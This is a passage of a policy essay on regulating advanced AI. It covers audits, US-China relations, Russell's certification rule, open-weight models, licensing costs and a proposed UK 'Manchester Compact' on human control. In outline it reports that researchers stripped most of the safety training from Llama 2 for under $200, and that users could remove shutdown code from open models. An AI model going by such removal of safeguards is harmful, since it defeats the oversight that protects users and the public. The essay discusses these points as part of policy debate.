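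The accord may still matter because it brings outside auditors into companies whose frameworks had hardly mentioned them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) also reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. But a binding audit requirement would put the United States roughly where Illinois will be in 2028, and a company could still release a model before the auditors had finished.

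The United States and China have made less progress together. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Amodei's November essay does mention one practical result, a hotline for the two governments to report AI incidents to each other. This falls far short of an agreement to prevent incidents, but it requires some trust and could create more.

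China has reasons for suspicion too. Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety but keep restricting Chinese access to advanced chips. This may well look to Chinese officials like a plan to slow down together while America stays ahead. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic". One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks that slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear treaties. Inspectors could count missiles, which only governments owned, but AI software is easy to copy and mostly built by private companies.

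A country can apply Russell's rule without other countries' agreement, which is a practical advantage over a general slowdown. It can require certificates for every AI system sold on its territory, and foreign companies would then have to meet the same standard as domestic ones or give up that market. This wouldn't stop another country from building a dangerous system for its own use, so it can't replace a treaty on AGI, but governments don't need to wait for one before regulating ordinary products.

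### Models that nobody can recall

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the models. Once thousands of people have copies, the developer can't take the model back, and a regulator's order to withdraw it would have almost no effect.

This makes evidence before release more important for open-weight models, but also much harder to supply, because users can change the model. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues removed most of the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. To prove such a model safe, a developer would have to cover every modification that users might make. That seems feasible only if the model lacks dangerous abilities altogether, so Russell's rule would probably allow only weak open models.

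His proposal that every copy should register itself and accept a shutdown command doesn't solve the problem, because users could remove that code as well. Checks built into hardware might prevent this, but existing computers don't have them. One country's rule also offers limited protection if a developer in another country publishes its model openly. An international agreement is therefore nearly necessary for these models.

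A ban on strong open models would hurt independent researchers, who use open weights to study how models work, and small companies and poorer countries, which use them to avoid depending on a few American and Chinese suppliers. Russell would presumably say that the benefits of open models don't justify an irreversible risk to everyone. That argument is convincing for a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

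### Who could afford a licence?

Large companies can pay for safety evidence more easily than small ones, so a licensing regime might protect the companies that already lead. Chatham House, a London think tank, advises people in *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) to take Anthropic's warning seriously, but not to treat it as "cover for entrenching US labs or escalating rivalry with Beijing".

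The objection applies more strongly to Amodei's safety car than to Russell's certificate. In Formula One, drivers may not overtake behind the safety car, so whoever was leading when it came out stays in front. A limit on the rate of progress could likewise keep the leading AI company in front. Under certification, a newcomer with a safer design could reach the market while the leaders were still trying to explain their black boxes, and could take the lead if it could afford the process.

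American state laws deal with the cost by exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue. That is sensible for paperwork, but a small company can also build a dangerous model. A threshold based on a model's capabilities, like the one Amodei proposes for certificates, would fit Russell's argument better. The computing power to train one of the most advanced models costs so much that a company that can pay for it can probably also afford to have the model examined. For smaller developers, governments could pay the evaluators, which would also make the evaluators less dependent on the companies they judge.

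A harder problem is that established AI companies may help to write the rules. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic withheld its support for California's 2024 bill until lawmakers had removed key provisions, and that experts have criticised a leaked draft of the company's own bill for weakening the states' efforts. The institute campaigns against the company, so its account is not neutral. Still, lawmakers who depend on a few companies for technical advice are likely to adopt rules those companies accept, which might exclude Russell's.

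### The Manchester Compact

According to Faggella, Russell expects international cooperation to begin with general principles before governments attempt anything more difficult. The British government has started in much the same way. On 30 November 2026, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office published his call for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants to use the position to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

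The compact's aim is the same as Russell's, and the United States and China both belong to the G20. But a government could accept the principle of human control and still let companies release whatever they liked, since no company says it intends to lose control. The compact's independent checks could become Russell's rule if governments agreed to keep any system off the market until it passes them. Burnham hasn't proposed this so far. He has also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee called for such a bill in September.
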